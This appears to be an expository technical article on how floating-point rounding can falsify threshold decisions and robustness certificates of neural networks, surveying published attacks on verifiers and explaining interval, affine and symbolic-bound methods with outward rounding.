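# Checking threshold decisions of neural networks with verified arithmetic

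## Threshold decisions and floating-point rounding

A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, called weights, which a training procedure fits to data. It outputs one or more numbers, often called scores. Programs that use a network usually turn these scores into a decision, such as whether to block a payment or whether to label a picture a cat or a dog. They do this by checking whether a score exceeds a limit or which of several scores is highest. A threshold decision is a yes-or-no answer obtained by comparing a network output with a fixed value or with another output.

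Computers evaluate neural networks with numbers of limited precision and round most intermediate results, so the computed score differs slightly from the score that the network's formula defines. This difference can change the decision when the score is close to the threshold. Verified arithmetic refers to methods that either give a proven bound on the error or avoid it altogether.

### Networks and margins

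A feed-forward network sends its input through a sequence of layers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses the standard notation φ(W·z + b) for a layer, where z is the input vector, W is a weight matrix, b is a bias vector and φ is an activation function applied to each entry. The most common activation function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The rest of the layer's computation is multiplication and addition. Each entry of W·z + b is a weighted sum, w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ + b, which has about a thousand terms in a layer with a thousand inputs.

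A threshold decision depends on the sign of a difference, called the margin. If a filter blocks messages that score above 0.5, the margin is the score minus 0.5, and the filter blocks a message when its margin is positive. A sign test is the same decision with a threshold of zero. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a class wins when its score minus each rival's score is positive; with ten classes, there are nine margins to check. These subtractions are weighted sums, like those in the network's other layers, so they can be attached to the network as an extra layer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) does this to turn a question about classes into a question about signs.

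Whether a tie, meaning a margin of exactly zero, passes the check depends on the criterion. It passes under Szász and colleagues' criterion, which requires differences of at least zero, but fails under Murray's, which requires strictly positive margins.

A point decision concerns one input, such as whether the margin is positive for a particular image. A region decision is the claim that the answer is the same for every input in a set. The best-known example is robustness. A classifier is robust at an input x with radius ε if it gives every input within distance ε of x the same class as x. Running the network once answers a point decision, though rounding can make the answer wrong. Running it on sample inputs cannot prove a region decision in real arithmetic, however many samples are used, because the region contains infinitely many inputs.

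### Floating-point numbers

*Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) defines a binary floating-point number as M · 2^(e−p+1). Here M is a positive or negative whole number, or zero, with at most p binary digits, where p is the precision of the format. The exponent e sets the scale of the number and lies in a fixed range. The gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two. In float32, where p is 24, the numbers between 1 and 2 are 2^-23 apart, roughly 0.00000012, while those between 2^24 and 2^25 are 2 apart, so float32 cannot represent the odd whole numbers in that range.

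Exact results often fall in the gaps between floating-point numbers. Even the constant 0.1 does, because its binary expansion repeats forever, as Goldberg points out in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*. The IEEE 754 standard, which most processors follow, requires the four basic operations to return the exact result, rounded once. The usual rule is to round to the nearest floating-point number and, if the exact result lies halfway between two neighbours, to choose the one whose last binary digit is 0.

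The unit roundoff, u, limits the relative error of one such operation. With rounding to nearest it is 2^-p. Write fl(x + y) for the computed sum; then

fl(x + y) = (x + y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

and the same holds for the other operations, with two exceptions. A product or quotient very close to zero can lose more of its digits, so there the model needs a small absolute error as well. And a result can be too large for the format.

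| Format | Precision p | Unit roundoff u | Largest finite value | Smallest missing positive whole number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 2^-8 | 3.39 · 10^38 | 257 |
| float16 | 11 | 2^-11 | 6.55 · 10^4 | 2,049 |
| float32 | 24 | 2^-24 | 3.40 · 10^38 | 16,777,217 |
| float64 | 53 | 2^-53 | 1.80 · 10^308 | 2^53 + 1 |

PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used machine-learning libraries, use float32 by default, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025). Specialised hardware often uses 16-bit or 8-bit formats.

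Overflow occurs when a result exceeds the largest finite value, and under rounding to nearest it produces infinity. In float16, the sum 40,000 + 40,000 overflows. If two competing scores both overflow to positive infinity, they compare as equal, whatever their correct values. Subtracting one infinity from the other gives a special value, "not a number", for which both "greater than zero" and "less than zero" are false. The error formula above does not cover these cases, so any guarantee based on it has to rule out overflow separately.

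### One sum, two answers

A neuron with three inputs, all equal to 1, and weights 2^24, 1 and −2^24 computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. A program then tests whether the result is greater than zero. In exact arithmetic the result is 1, so the test succeeds.

In float32, the sum is computed from left to right, starting with 2^24 + 1. This lies exactly halfway between the neighbouring float32 numbers 2^24 and 2^24 + 2. Under the halfway rule it rounds to 2^24, so the 1 is lost. Subtracting 2^24 then leaves 0, and the answer is no. Float64 can represent 2^24 + 1 exactly, so the subtraction gives 1 and the answer is yes. Szász and colleagues use this sum to detect the precision of the machine on which a network runs.

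Each operation here worked correctly. The first addition has a relative error of 1/(2^24 + 1), just within the unit roundoff, and the subtraction is exact. But the subtraction removed the large part of the number and left the error from the addition. Goldberg calls this catastrophic cancellation and gives a three-digit decimal example. For b = 3.34, a = 1.22 and c = 2.28, the exact value of b² − 4ac is 0.0292, but b² rounds to 11.2 and 4ac to 11.1, so the computed value is 0.1. A small relative error in each operation therefore does not guarantee a small relative error in the margin, and a margin near zero is very often what remains after large terms cancel.

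The order of the terms also matters. In float32, 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1, because the large terms cancel before the 1 is added. Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ. A formula for a weighted sum does not specify how its terms are grouped, and the grouping varies between libraries and machines.

The final comparison adds no error, because comparing two floating-point numbers involves no rounding. Subtracting them first is usually safe too. All numbers in a format are whole multiples of the smallest positive one, so two different scores differ by at least that much, and rounding cannot turn the difference into zero or reverse its sign. However, some systems replace very small results with zero, and there a program that subtracts first can report a tie between different scores. Wrong decisions come from errors in the scores, and sometimes in the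 threshold. For example, a float32 program that tests "score > 0.1" compares the score with the float32 number nearest to 0.1, which is about 0.1000000015. A score equal to that number is greater than 0.1, but the test returns false because the program's threshold has the same value.

### Three computations

A proof of a decision can be about any of three computations, which are easy to confuse.

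The real-arithmetic network is the mathematical function that the weights define, with no rounding. Most of the theory is about this function, and most verifiers (programs that try to prove properties of networks) analyze it.

The deployed network is the computation that actually runs, including its number format, order of operations, libraries and hardware. Its inputs are limited to those that the format can represent. If the order of additions can change between runs, the same input can produce different outputs, and Szász and colleagues then define the output as the set of all values that can occur. For some machines, the deployed network is hard to specify. Boldo and colleagues complain that machine-learning hardware often lacks clear documentation of its arithmetic, so people have to guess the rules from carefully designed tests.

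The third computation is the verifier's own arithmetic, which may also round. Murray therefore asks for rounding to be accounted for in both the network's execution and the checking program. Accounting for it in only one is not enough. A verifier that computes the neuron above in float64 gets 1 and reports "greater than zero", which is correct for the real-arithmetic network but wrong for a deployed network that runs in float32 from left to right. Switching the verifier to exact fractions would not change the result, because it would still be checking the real-arithmetic network instead of the deployed one.

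A region decision can fail in the same way. The SoftSign activation function, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows, so in real arithmetic every x of at least 15 gives a value of at least 15/16, or 0.9375. Manino and colleagues give a float32 counterexample in which an input of about 15.00000286 produces a value of about 0.93749994, which is below 0.9375. The halfway rule is again the cause. The denominator, 16.00000286, falls midway between two float32 numbers and rounds up, which makes the quotient slightly too small.

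VNN-LIB is the common language for writing queries to neural network verifiers. To show that a score always exceeds 0.5 on some region, a user asks whether any input there gives a score of at most 0.5; the property holds if the answer is no. Version 1.0 had no way to state a number type, so users had no standard way to specify whether they meant the network as a function on the real numbers or the network that runs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) makes the type compulsory. The user writes a type such as float32, or writes "real", which lets the verifier treat the network as a function on the real numbers but means that the result may not hold for the network that runs. I think this caveat matters in practice, because published verifiers have certified decisions that the running network violates.

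### Why a sound method needs the answer "undecided"

A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it proves every true property, given enough time. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that never claims a proof is sound and one that declares everything proved is complete. Szász and colleagues give a less trivial example of a complete but unsound method, which searches the deployed network for a counterexample and reports "true" if it finds none. This method never rejects a true property, but it accepts a false one whenever it misses the counterexample. A method can also be sound for the real-arithmetic network and unsound for the deployed one, so calling it sound means little without specifying the network.

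Sound methods mostly work with bounds. Consider a verifier that uses float32 and, when a result falls between two adjacent float32 numbers, keeps those numbers as the lower and upper bounds. For 2^24 + 1, the bounds are 2^24 and 2^24 + 2. Subtracting 2^24 gives the interval from 0 to 2. The bounds are correct for both real arithmetic and float32, because the interval contains both results, 1 and 0 respectively, but they do not settle whether the margin is greater than zero. Returning yes or no here would be a guess, which would make the method unsound, so the verifier needs a third answer, undecided, for when the bounds include the threshold.

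Higher precision often narrows the bounds enough to determine the real-arithmetic network's decision. At a tie, where the true margin is zero, it may never do so, because any interval of nonzero width that contains the margin has zero inside it or at an endpoint. In practice, complete methods also need the third answer, because they can take too long to finish.

### What "without a closed-form expression" means

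An expression is closed-form if it combines constants and variables through finitely many operations and functions that mathematicians regard as basic. If max(0, x) counts as basic, a ReLU network has a closed-form expression, which is the very long formula produced by substituting each layer into the next. Here the term covers only formulas that give the sign of the margin, or its smallest and largest values over a region, without working through the network's operations, and no such formula exists.

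Checking a point decision is difficult mostly because the calculation is long. The formula is known, but evaluating it takes thousands or billions of operations, and nearly every one can introduce a rounding error.

A region decision has a more fundamental difficulty. At any given input, each ReLU either passes its argument on or outputs zero. Once it is fixed which ReLUs do which, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming, a standard method, can efficiently find its smallest margin over a region with flat sides. But 100 ReLUs allow up to 2^100 such patterns, about 10^30. Deciding whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints leads to an output that satisfies others is NP-complete for networks with exact rational arithmetic. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that the problem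 stays NP-complete for networks that compute in a fixed finite-width format. A formula that solved it quickly in every case would prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists do not expect.

Because floating-point formats are finite, one way to check a decision is to try every input. Float32 has about a billion numbers between 0 and 1, so this is feasible for a function of one variable, and Manino and colleagues settled their test questions about single activation functions this way. But two inputs already give about 10^18 combinations, and a small image has hundreds of pixels. To guarantee a decision for all but the smallest networks, a verifier has to go through each multiplication, addition and activation in turn, establish its exact result or bounds that certainly contain it, and carry these forward to the margin.

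## Certificates that rounding made false

A false certificate states a guarantee that the deployed network violates. Two inputs are enough to show that a robustness certificate is false: one that the verifier certifies as robust at some radius, and another within that radius of the first that the deployed network classifies differently. Researchers have been collecting such pairs since 2020. Most of the pairs involve inputs or weights chosen to produce a false certificate, so the reported numbers need careful interpretation.

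### Inputs at the edge of a certificate

Jia and Rinard (2020) carried out the first systematic search in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that rewrites a region decision as a mixed-integer linear program, which is the problem of minimizing a linear expression under linear constraints with some variables restricted to whole numbers. MIPVerify uses these variables, each 0 or 1, to record the state of each ReLU. Gurobi, a general-purpose commercial solver, then searches for the smallest margin in the region, and MIPVerify certifies the input as robust if that margin is positive.

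Some robust inputs must have a smallest margin very close to zero. Let f(x) be the smallest margin over the region around x in the real-arithmetic network. This function is continuous, positive where the network is robust, and negative where some point of the region gets another class. A path from a robust input to one where f is negative must therefore pass through inputs where f(x) is positive but tiny, such as 10^-9. The certificate for such an input is correct in real arithmetic, but a rounding error of 10^-8 in the deployed network can change the class at the point with the smallest margin.

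To find such inputs, Jia and Rinard gradually darkened test images and ran MIPVerify at each step, looking for the point where lowering the brightness factor by another 10^-7 would lose the certificate. They then took the image with the smallest margin in the region, changed its pixels at random by up to 2·10^-7, and kept the changes that lowered the computed margin. The network's outputs fluctuate irregularly at this scale. In the example they plotted, every ReLU kept its state, so rounding alone caused the fluctuation.

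The experiment covered two small networks, one for MNIST (handwritten digits) and one for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), with 32 certified images for each. The radius, the most that any single pixel could change, was 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Each network ran with five different implementations of its convolution layers, all available through PyTorch, which gave 320 cases. The search refuted the certificate in 82 of them, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 refutations in its 64 cases, while the other four implementations had between 8 and 18 each. The remaining 238 certificates could still be false. In many of those cases the solver ran out of time before the search got close enough to the boundary.

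Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier that computes a lower bound on the margin instead of its exact minimum. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Because its bounds are loose, it certifies an input only if the true minimum margin is somewhat above zero, and this slack was larger than the small rounding errors of an ordinary network. CROWN did issue a false certificate for a network whose weights the researchers had designed themselves, where rounding errors exceeded the slack, and they could refute that certificate with all five implementations.

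Jia and Rinard reject the fix of verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the rounding error is smaller than the difference between the two radii. The error depends on the network, and whoever supplies the weights can enlarge it.

### Errors inside the solver

The certificates in that experiment could have been correct for the real-arithmetic network and false only for the deployed one. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) obtained certificates from MIPVerify that were false for both. They designed a small network with a single input between 0 and 1, built so that some inputs in that range got a different class from the input 0.75. In every setting they tried, MIPVerify reported that no such input existed, whether it used a commercial solver (Gurobi or CPLEX) or the open-source GLPK.

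The cause was the kind of cancellation that turned 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 into zero in the previous section. The network added its terms in an order that gave the right answer. The solvers rearrange the arithmetic according to their own rules, many of them trade secrets, and lost the term that mattered. The first version of the network had conspicuously large weights, but a less conspicuous version misled all three solvers in more than 90% of trials at the mildest setting and in every trial at the others. Zombori and colleagues suggest adding very small random changes to the weights before verification as a defence, but they expect other attacks to get around it.

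Nobody would train such a network by accident, so the experiment doesn't measure how often solvers go wrong in ordinary use. It does show that the running MIPVerify program was not complete, although its mathematical method was.

Solvers of this type also let a candidate solution violate each constraint by up to a feasibility tolerance, typically about 10^-6, because a solution computed in floating point rarely satisfies every constraint exactly. They use a similar tolerance to decide what counts as a whole number. Suppose a constraint caps a ReLU's output at 1,000·a, where a is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 otherwise. If the solver accepts a = 0.000001 as zero, the output can be as large as 0.001 when it should be exactly 0, and later layers can magnify the error.

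Loosening the constraints lets in extra candidates, so on its own it mostly leads to false counterexamples. These are fairly harmless because the user can run the network on them and see whether the class really changes. A false proof is harder to catch because it gives the user no input to run. It arises when a rounded bound makes the solver discard part of the region that contains a genuine counterexample. A positive minimum margin is also unreliable if it is smaller than the solver's own error. In their search, Jia and Rinard allowed for an error of 3·10^-6 on either side of the solver's reported minimum.

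### Radii that came out too large

Some certifiers return a radius instead of a yes or no. For a classifier that takes the sign of w·x + b, the exact radius has a simple formula,

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. This is the distance from x to the decision boundary. Take w = (1, 1, 1), b = 0 and x = (1, 0, 0), so that R = 1/√3, or 0.57735 to five digits. A computer that keeps three decimal digits rounds √3 to 1.73 and 1/1.73 to 0.578. The certified radius is now slightly too large, and a point just across the boundary, at a distance of 0.5775, lies inside it.

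In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for such points in real floating-point formats. Their method moves directly toward the decision boundary, then samples neighbouring floating-point numbers near the edge of the certified radius, where a point's distance from the original input can fall short of the radius only in the thirteenth decimal place. Unlike Zombori and colleagues, they attacked unmodified models.

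Measuring the distance between two inputs also involves rounding, so successes were counted in two ways. The weaker criterion counts a pair if its computed distance is at most the certified radius. Under this criterion, the attack succeeded on more than 50% of inputs for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear classifier on MNIST, and up to 15% for a neural network on MNIST. But a computed distance can round down, so some of these pairs may lie outside the radius. The stronger criterion requires a proven upper bound on the distance to be within the radius. Success rates were lower but still above zero, and these cases are better evidence because they prove that the certificate was false.

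Jin and colleagues considered subtracting a small constant from every radius and found no constant that was safe in general. The overestimate of the radius grows with the number of input features and operations. They could still attack some models after subtracting 0.1, and the errors they exploited ranged from about 10^-13 to 10^3. They recommend computing the radius with outward rounding, so that rounding errors can only make it smaller.

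### What followed, and what counts as a counterexample

These three studies tested software that is now several years old, and some of the tools have changed since. Developers have built certifiers that round outward or compute in exact fractions, and a few verifiers account for the deployed network's rounding. In work on attacks, Szász and colleagues planted failures that only a particular execution environment triggers. Most verifiers still assume real arithmetic. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among those that assume it for both the network and their own computation. α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, in 2025 and 2026.

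Rounding has also affected the competition's scoring. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they reject a proof when another tool supplies an input that violates the property. In 2025 they found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), therefore gives two sets of scores. The first accepts a counterexample only if it exactly violated the property when the organisers reran the network, and the second also accepts one that came within 10^-6 of a violation. The table gives the number of incorrect results in the main track, including violations reported without a counterexample.

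| Tool | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no incorrect results under either rule. SobolBox relies on sampling and does not claim to be sound, so its errors have little to do with rounding. For the other four tools, the tolerance raised the total from 7 to 58. All 51 additional errors were proofs that had counted as correct under the exact rule. NNV lost enough points to drop from fifth place to sixth, behind nnenum.

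Those 51 should not be counted as false certificates, because the tolerant rule checks a slightly different property from the original one. Suppose the property is that a score always exceeds 0.5, and the lowest score in the region is 0.5000004. The property is true, and a tool that proves it is right. But an input that reaches 0.5000004 is within 10^-6 of a violation, so the tolerant rule accepts it as a counterexample and penalises the proof.

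*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that avoids this. The input must now lie exactly within the specified region, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample counts in full and can overturn another tool's proof. If the output only comes within 10^-4 of a violation, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but other tools' proofs stand. This tolerance protects tools whose counterexamples are valid in real arithmetic but fail in ONNX Runtime because of rounding.

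The new rule makes the scoring repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds. Its result for a borderline input applies to one deployed network, and another machine may give a different result.

### Counterexamples to a formally verified certifier

The early results left open whether a cautious method might be safe in practice. CROWN's slack had protected it on ordinary networks, and certifiers that use a Lipschitz constant have similar slack. A Lipschitz constant L means that the margin changes by at most L·d between two inputs at distance d. If the margin at x is greater than L·ε, it stays positive everywhere within distance ε, so the certifier declares x robust. To be quick and sound, certifiers use an L that holds across the whole input space, which usually overstates how much the margin changes near any particular x.

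Rounding in the certifier itself can make this check accept a false certificate. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports that an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues computed L = 0 for a network with two tiny weights. L = 0 would mean that the margin never changes, so any positive margin passes at any radius, even though the network's class switches as the input passes zero. For the same network, Tobler and colleagues' certifier, which computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, gives a safe bound of about 7.3·10^-12.

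The remaining source of error was rounding in the network's execution, which the proof does not cover. Murray tested the verified certifier on three float32 networks, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. He first checked whether there were any counterexamples, meaning inputs that the certifier declared robust although the float32 network gave a different class to a point within the radius. His search started from a test image, crossed the decision boundary and then narrowed down the crossing point by repeated halving until it found a counterexample. He stopped at 30 for each network. A separate program used exact fractions to confirm the distance and the certificate for every pair, and checked that the network gave the two inputs different classes.

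The radii were between about 4·10^-8 and 2·10^-6. They were roughly proportional to the number format's unit roundoff, ranging from 10^-16 to 5·10^-15 in float64 and from about 4·10^-4 to 9·10^-3 in float16.

He then ran a second search under conditions closer to practical use. For every certified test image, he looked for another image that the float32 network classified differently, within the standard radius at which Tobler and colleagues had evaluated that network (between 0.141 and 0.3). Both images had to have ordinary 8-bit pixel values. The search found no such image for any of the three networks.

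A short calculation shows why such pairs are hard to find. Write m for the real-arithmetic margin and m̂ for the margin that the float32 network computes. The certifier has accepted x because m̂(x) > L·ε. For a second input x′ to get another class, the computed margin must fall from m̂(x) to zero or below. The real margin falls by m(x) − m(x′), which is at most L·ε, and rounding has to supply the rest, which is at least

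[m̂(x) − L·ε] + [L·ε − (m(x) − m(x′))].

The first bracket is the amount by which x passed the check, and the second is the amount by which L·ε overstates the real fall. If the computed margin is 2, L·ε is 1.5 and the real margin falls by 0.9, rounding has to contribute at least 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Rounding errors in an ordinary float32 network are much smaller than that. But at a radius of 10^-7, L·ε is also tiny, and near the decision boundary both brackets can be as small as a rounding error.

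In the last experiment, Murray altered the weights of the three networks so that rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude, while the real-arithmetic function and the Lipschitz constants stayed almost or exactly the same. The MNIST network's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the other two networks lost less than two percentage points each. The certifier still declared 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST test images robust, but this time the same search found counterexamples at the standard radii.

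| Network | Standard radius | Refuted, original weights | Refuted, altered weights | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are lower bounds, because the search tests only a tiny fraction of the images within the radius. It makes up to five attempts from each certified image, each with 200 steps guided by the slope of the network's scores, and tests only the images it passes through. The search also covers only 8-bit pixels, which leaves out most float32 inputs, some of which might refute more certificates. The 30 counterexamples per network in the first experiment are an even weaker guide to the total, because Murray stopped at 30.

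The zeros for the original weights come from the same incomplete search, so they do not prove that those certificates are correct.

### Is rounding negligible for ordinary models?

Much of this evidence supports the view that rounding error is small enough to ignore, at least in float32 and at the radii people care about. Murray found no counterexample on the unaltered networks at their standard radii, and Jia and Rinard had to bring images extremely close to the edge of a certificate before rounding made a difference. Although α,β-CROWN assumes real arithmetic, the organisers of the 2025 competition accepted all 1,493 of its proofs in the main track under both rules. A wrong proof can still go unnoticed, however, if no other tool finds a counterexample.

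This view depends on the number format. In float16, the largest radius at which Murray found counterexamples is only about 16 to 33 times smaller than the standard radii, compared with at least 70,000 times smaller in float32. Evidence from float32 networks is therefore a poor guide to networks that run in 16 bits.

A verifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot tell an ordinary model from an altered one. Murray's altered networks had nearly the same accuracy and margins as the originals, and identical Lipschitz constants. The only important difference was the size of the rounding errors, which the certifier never computes. A larger Lipschitz constant would not help, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no constant multiplied by the distance between them can always cover it.

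How much this matters depends on where the weights come from. Someone who trained a float32 network in the usual way can reasonably expect from experience that its certificates at normal radii will hold, but has no guarantee. That expectation has no basis for a network from an untrusted source. Jia and Rinard had this situation in mind, as did Zombori and colleagues, in which a buyer or a certification authority accepts somebody else's network because a verifier has approved it. To rule out such false certificates, the verifier has to bound the rounding errors of the particular network it is checking. Murray's repaired certifier does this, and it rejects every certificate that his searches refuted.

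## Interval and affine arithmetic with outward rounding

A verifier can account for rounding errors by computing with pairs of bounds instead of single numbers. Interval arithmetic takes a lower and an upper bound for each input and propagates them through the network to get bounds on the margin. If both bounds lie on the same side of zero, the decision is settled for every input in the region; otherwise it is undecided. For a point decision, the two bounds on each input coincide, so any width in the final interval comes from rounding.

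### One rule per operation

| Operation | Resulting interval |
|---|---|
| [a, b] + [c, d] | [a + c, b + d] |
| −[a, b] | [−b, −a] |
| w · [a, b] | [wa, wb] if w ≥ 0, otherwise [wb, wa] |
| [a, b] · [c, d] | smallest and largest of ac, ad, bc, bd |
| ReLU([a, b]) | [max(0, a), max(0, b)] |

The verifier in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) relies on rules like these. Each rule returns an interval that contains every result the operation can give for numbers from the input intervals. So if the intervals entering a layer contain the true values, the intervals leaving it do too. Applying the rules layer by layer then gives an interval that contains the true margin, without a formula for the whole network. A new type of layer needs only one new rule.

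In a weighted sum, a negative weight swaps the two bounds. PyRAT therefore splits the weight matrix W into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻. If l and u are the vectors of lower and upper bounds on the layer's inputs and b is the bias vector, the new lower bounds are W⁺l + W⁻u + b and the new upper bounds are W⁺u + W⁻l + b. The whole calculation takes roughly twice as much compute as running the network.

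The endpoints in the table are exact numbers, which a computer may have to round. Outward rounding rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, using rounding modes that IEEE 754 provides. Suppose a computer keeps three decimal digits, the score is 0.337·x − 0.4, and x lies between 1.23 and 1.25. The exact products are 0.41451 and 0.42125. Outward rounding turns them into 0.414 and 0.422, so the score lies in [0.014, 0.022]. Rounding to nearest would give [0.015, 0.021], which leaves out the true score at x = 1.23, 0.01451. With a threshold of 0.0148, a verifier that rounds to nearest would wrongly accept the claim that every score in the region exceeds the threshold. With outward rounding, the result is undecided because the interval includes the threshold.

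Switching a processor between rounding modes takes time. A program can avoid some switches by staying in round-down mode and computing the upper bound on a + b as −((−a) + (−b)).

Bounds computed with outward rounding always contain the real-arithmetic result, whatever order the verifier adds the terms in, because the rounding can only widen the interval. They also contain the deployed network's result if that network performs the same operations in the same order and number format. If the order differs, the bounds can miss the network's result. For example, a verifier that computes 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 in float32 gets the interval [1, 1], which does not contain the 0 that a deployed network gets from 2^24 + 1 − 2^24.

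### Exponentials, sigmoid and tanh

The exponential function, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−x) and tanh all increase with x. An increasing function takes its smallest value on [a, b] at a and its largest at b, so a verifier only has to evaluate it at those two points.

IEEE 754 does not require a library's exponential function to return the correctly rounded result, so rounding the library's output down may still leave a lower bound that is too high. The verifier needs a proven limit η on the library's relative error. If the library returns E for e^a, the true value is at least E/(1 + η), and if it returns F for e^b, the true value is at most F/(1 − η). The verifier rounds the first quotient down and the second up. Library error limits often assume rounding to nearest, so a program that has changed the rounding mode may have to restore it before the call. To cover the deployed network as well, the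 verifier has to widen the interval again by the error of that network's library.

A verifier can bound the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), by bounding e^−x and then doing one interval addition and one interval division. For x in [−1, 1] this gives about [0.27, 0.73], which is the exact range apart from rounding. The equivalent formula e^x/(1 + e^x) gives about [0.10, 1.99], because interval division treats the numerator and denominator as independent. Its upper bound divides the largest numerator by the smallest denominator, although no single x produces both. For tanh, a verifier can use the identity tanh(x) = 2·sigmoid(2x) − 1.

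### Lost dependencies

The same problem arises throughout a network, because each layer uses the same inputs many times. Consider a small network with one input x between −1 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ − h₂ − x + 0.1.

If x is positive, h₁ equals x and h₂ is zero. If x is negative, h₁ is zero and h₂ equals −x. In both cases h₁ − h₂ equals x, so y is always 0.1 and the decision "y > 0" is always yes.

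Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for h₁ and for h₂, so their difference lies in [−1, 1]. Subtracting x widens this to [−2, 2], and adding 0.1 gives [−1.9, 2.1]. This interval includes zero, so it does not settle the decision. The interval is this wide because it covers combinations such as h₁ = 0, h₂ = 1 and x = 1, which cannot occur together. Rounding adds almost nothing to the width, so higher precision would not help.

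Affine arithmetic avoids much of this by recording where each uncertainty came from. It writes a quantity as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1:

x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + … + xₙεₙ.

Quantities that depend on the same source share a symbol, so the common part cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Apart from rounding, addition and multiplication by a weight are exact. A quantity's bounds are its central value x₀ plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The possible joint values of several such quantities form a zonotope, a centrally symmetric shape with flat sides, and verification papers usually use that name.

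A ReLU whose input may be positive or negative is not linear, so it needs an approximation. In 2018, Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced one in their verifier DeepZ. For an input between l < 0 and u > 0, they replace the ReLU's output with

λx + μ + μ·ε_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

This is a sloping band that contains the graph of the ReLU. Other slopes between 0 and 1 would also work, but this one gives the smallest area.

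In the example, x is simply ε₁. Both ReLUs have inputs between −1 and 1, so λ is 0.5 and μ is 0.25. This gives

h₁ = 0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂,
h₂ = −0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₃.

The ε₁ terms cancel in y = h₁ − h₂ − x + 0.1, leaving 0.1 + 0.25ε₂ − 0.25ε₃, which ranges from −0.4 to 0.6. This interval is a quarter as wide as the first result but still includes zero, because ε₂ and ε₃ are treated as independent even though both approximation errors depend on x.

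DeepZ encloses the sigmoid in a similar band. The sigmoid is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides, so its slope on any interval is smallest at one of the two ends. Let λ be this smallest slope. Then sigmoid(x) − λx never decreases, so its values at the two ends bound it in between. For x in [−1, 1], the result is 0.197x + 0.5, plus or minus 0.034. PyRAT instead uses the slope of the straight line joining the two ends of the curve, which narrows the band on this interval to about ±0.007. The resulting output range is slightly too wide, from 0.262 to 0.738 instead of 0.269 to 0.731. PyRAT always computes plain intervals alongside the affine forms, so it can keep whichever bounds are tighter.

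### Symbolic bounds

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepPoly, a verifier that tracks dependencies differently. DeepPoly gives each neuron an ordinary interval, plus one lower and one upper bound written as linear expressions in earlier neurons. To bound a neuron, it substitutes these expressions backward towards the inputs, so that shared terms can cancel.

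In their example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and a neuron adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂) to ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Each ReLU is at most 2, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4. DeepPoly bounds the two ReLUs from above by 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. These bounds add up to x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2.

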